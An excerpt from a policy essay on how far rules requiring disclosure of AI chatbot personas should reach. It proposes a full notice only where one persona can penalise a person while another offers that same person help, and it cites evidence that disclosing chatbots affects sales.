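The European Commission accepts that deceptive chatbots may distort people's behaviour despite a disclosure notice, and that the ban on manipulation could then apply. An employer shouldn't be able to defend an invented deadline by pointing out that the notice was correct.

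### The burden on harmless products

A rule that covered every pair of personas would apply to many ordinary services. A travel company might use one agent for bookings, another for refunds and a third for translation, and each switch could trigger a notice. Customers would learn to ignore the notices. The European Commission already worries about this "banner blindness" with AI labels and asks for notices that suit the context.

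Notices could also drive people away from services that help them. If a debtor learns that the hardship adviser and the enforcement officer share a system, she may avoid an adviser who could have reduced her payments. This risk is plausible because Luo and colleagues found that disclosing chatbots reduced sales, even though undisclosed chatbots sold as well as skilled staff.

A narrower requirement would reduce both drawbacks. Rules could require the full notice only when one persona can accuse, penalise or refuse someone and another offers to help that person with the same matter. That would cover the shop, the debt collector and the insurer with a "fraud reviewer" and a "claims helper". It would exclude a panel of tutors or a travel company's booking agents, which could use a single line on the welcome screen. Operators would argue about borderline cases, such as a sales manager who refuses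 discounts, but the test would be fairly clear.

An operator could still avoid the rule by giving both roles to one persona. A ban on invented threats and a duty to tell people how the operator will use their answers would apply no matter how many personas the system used.
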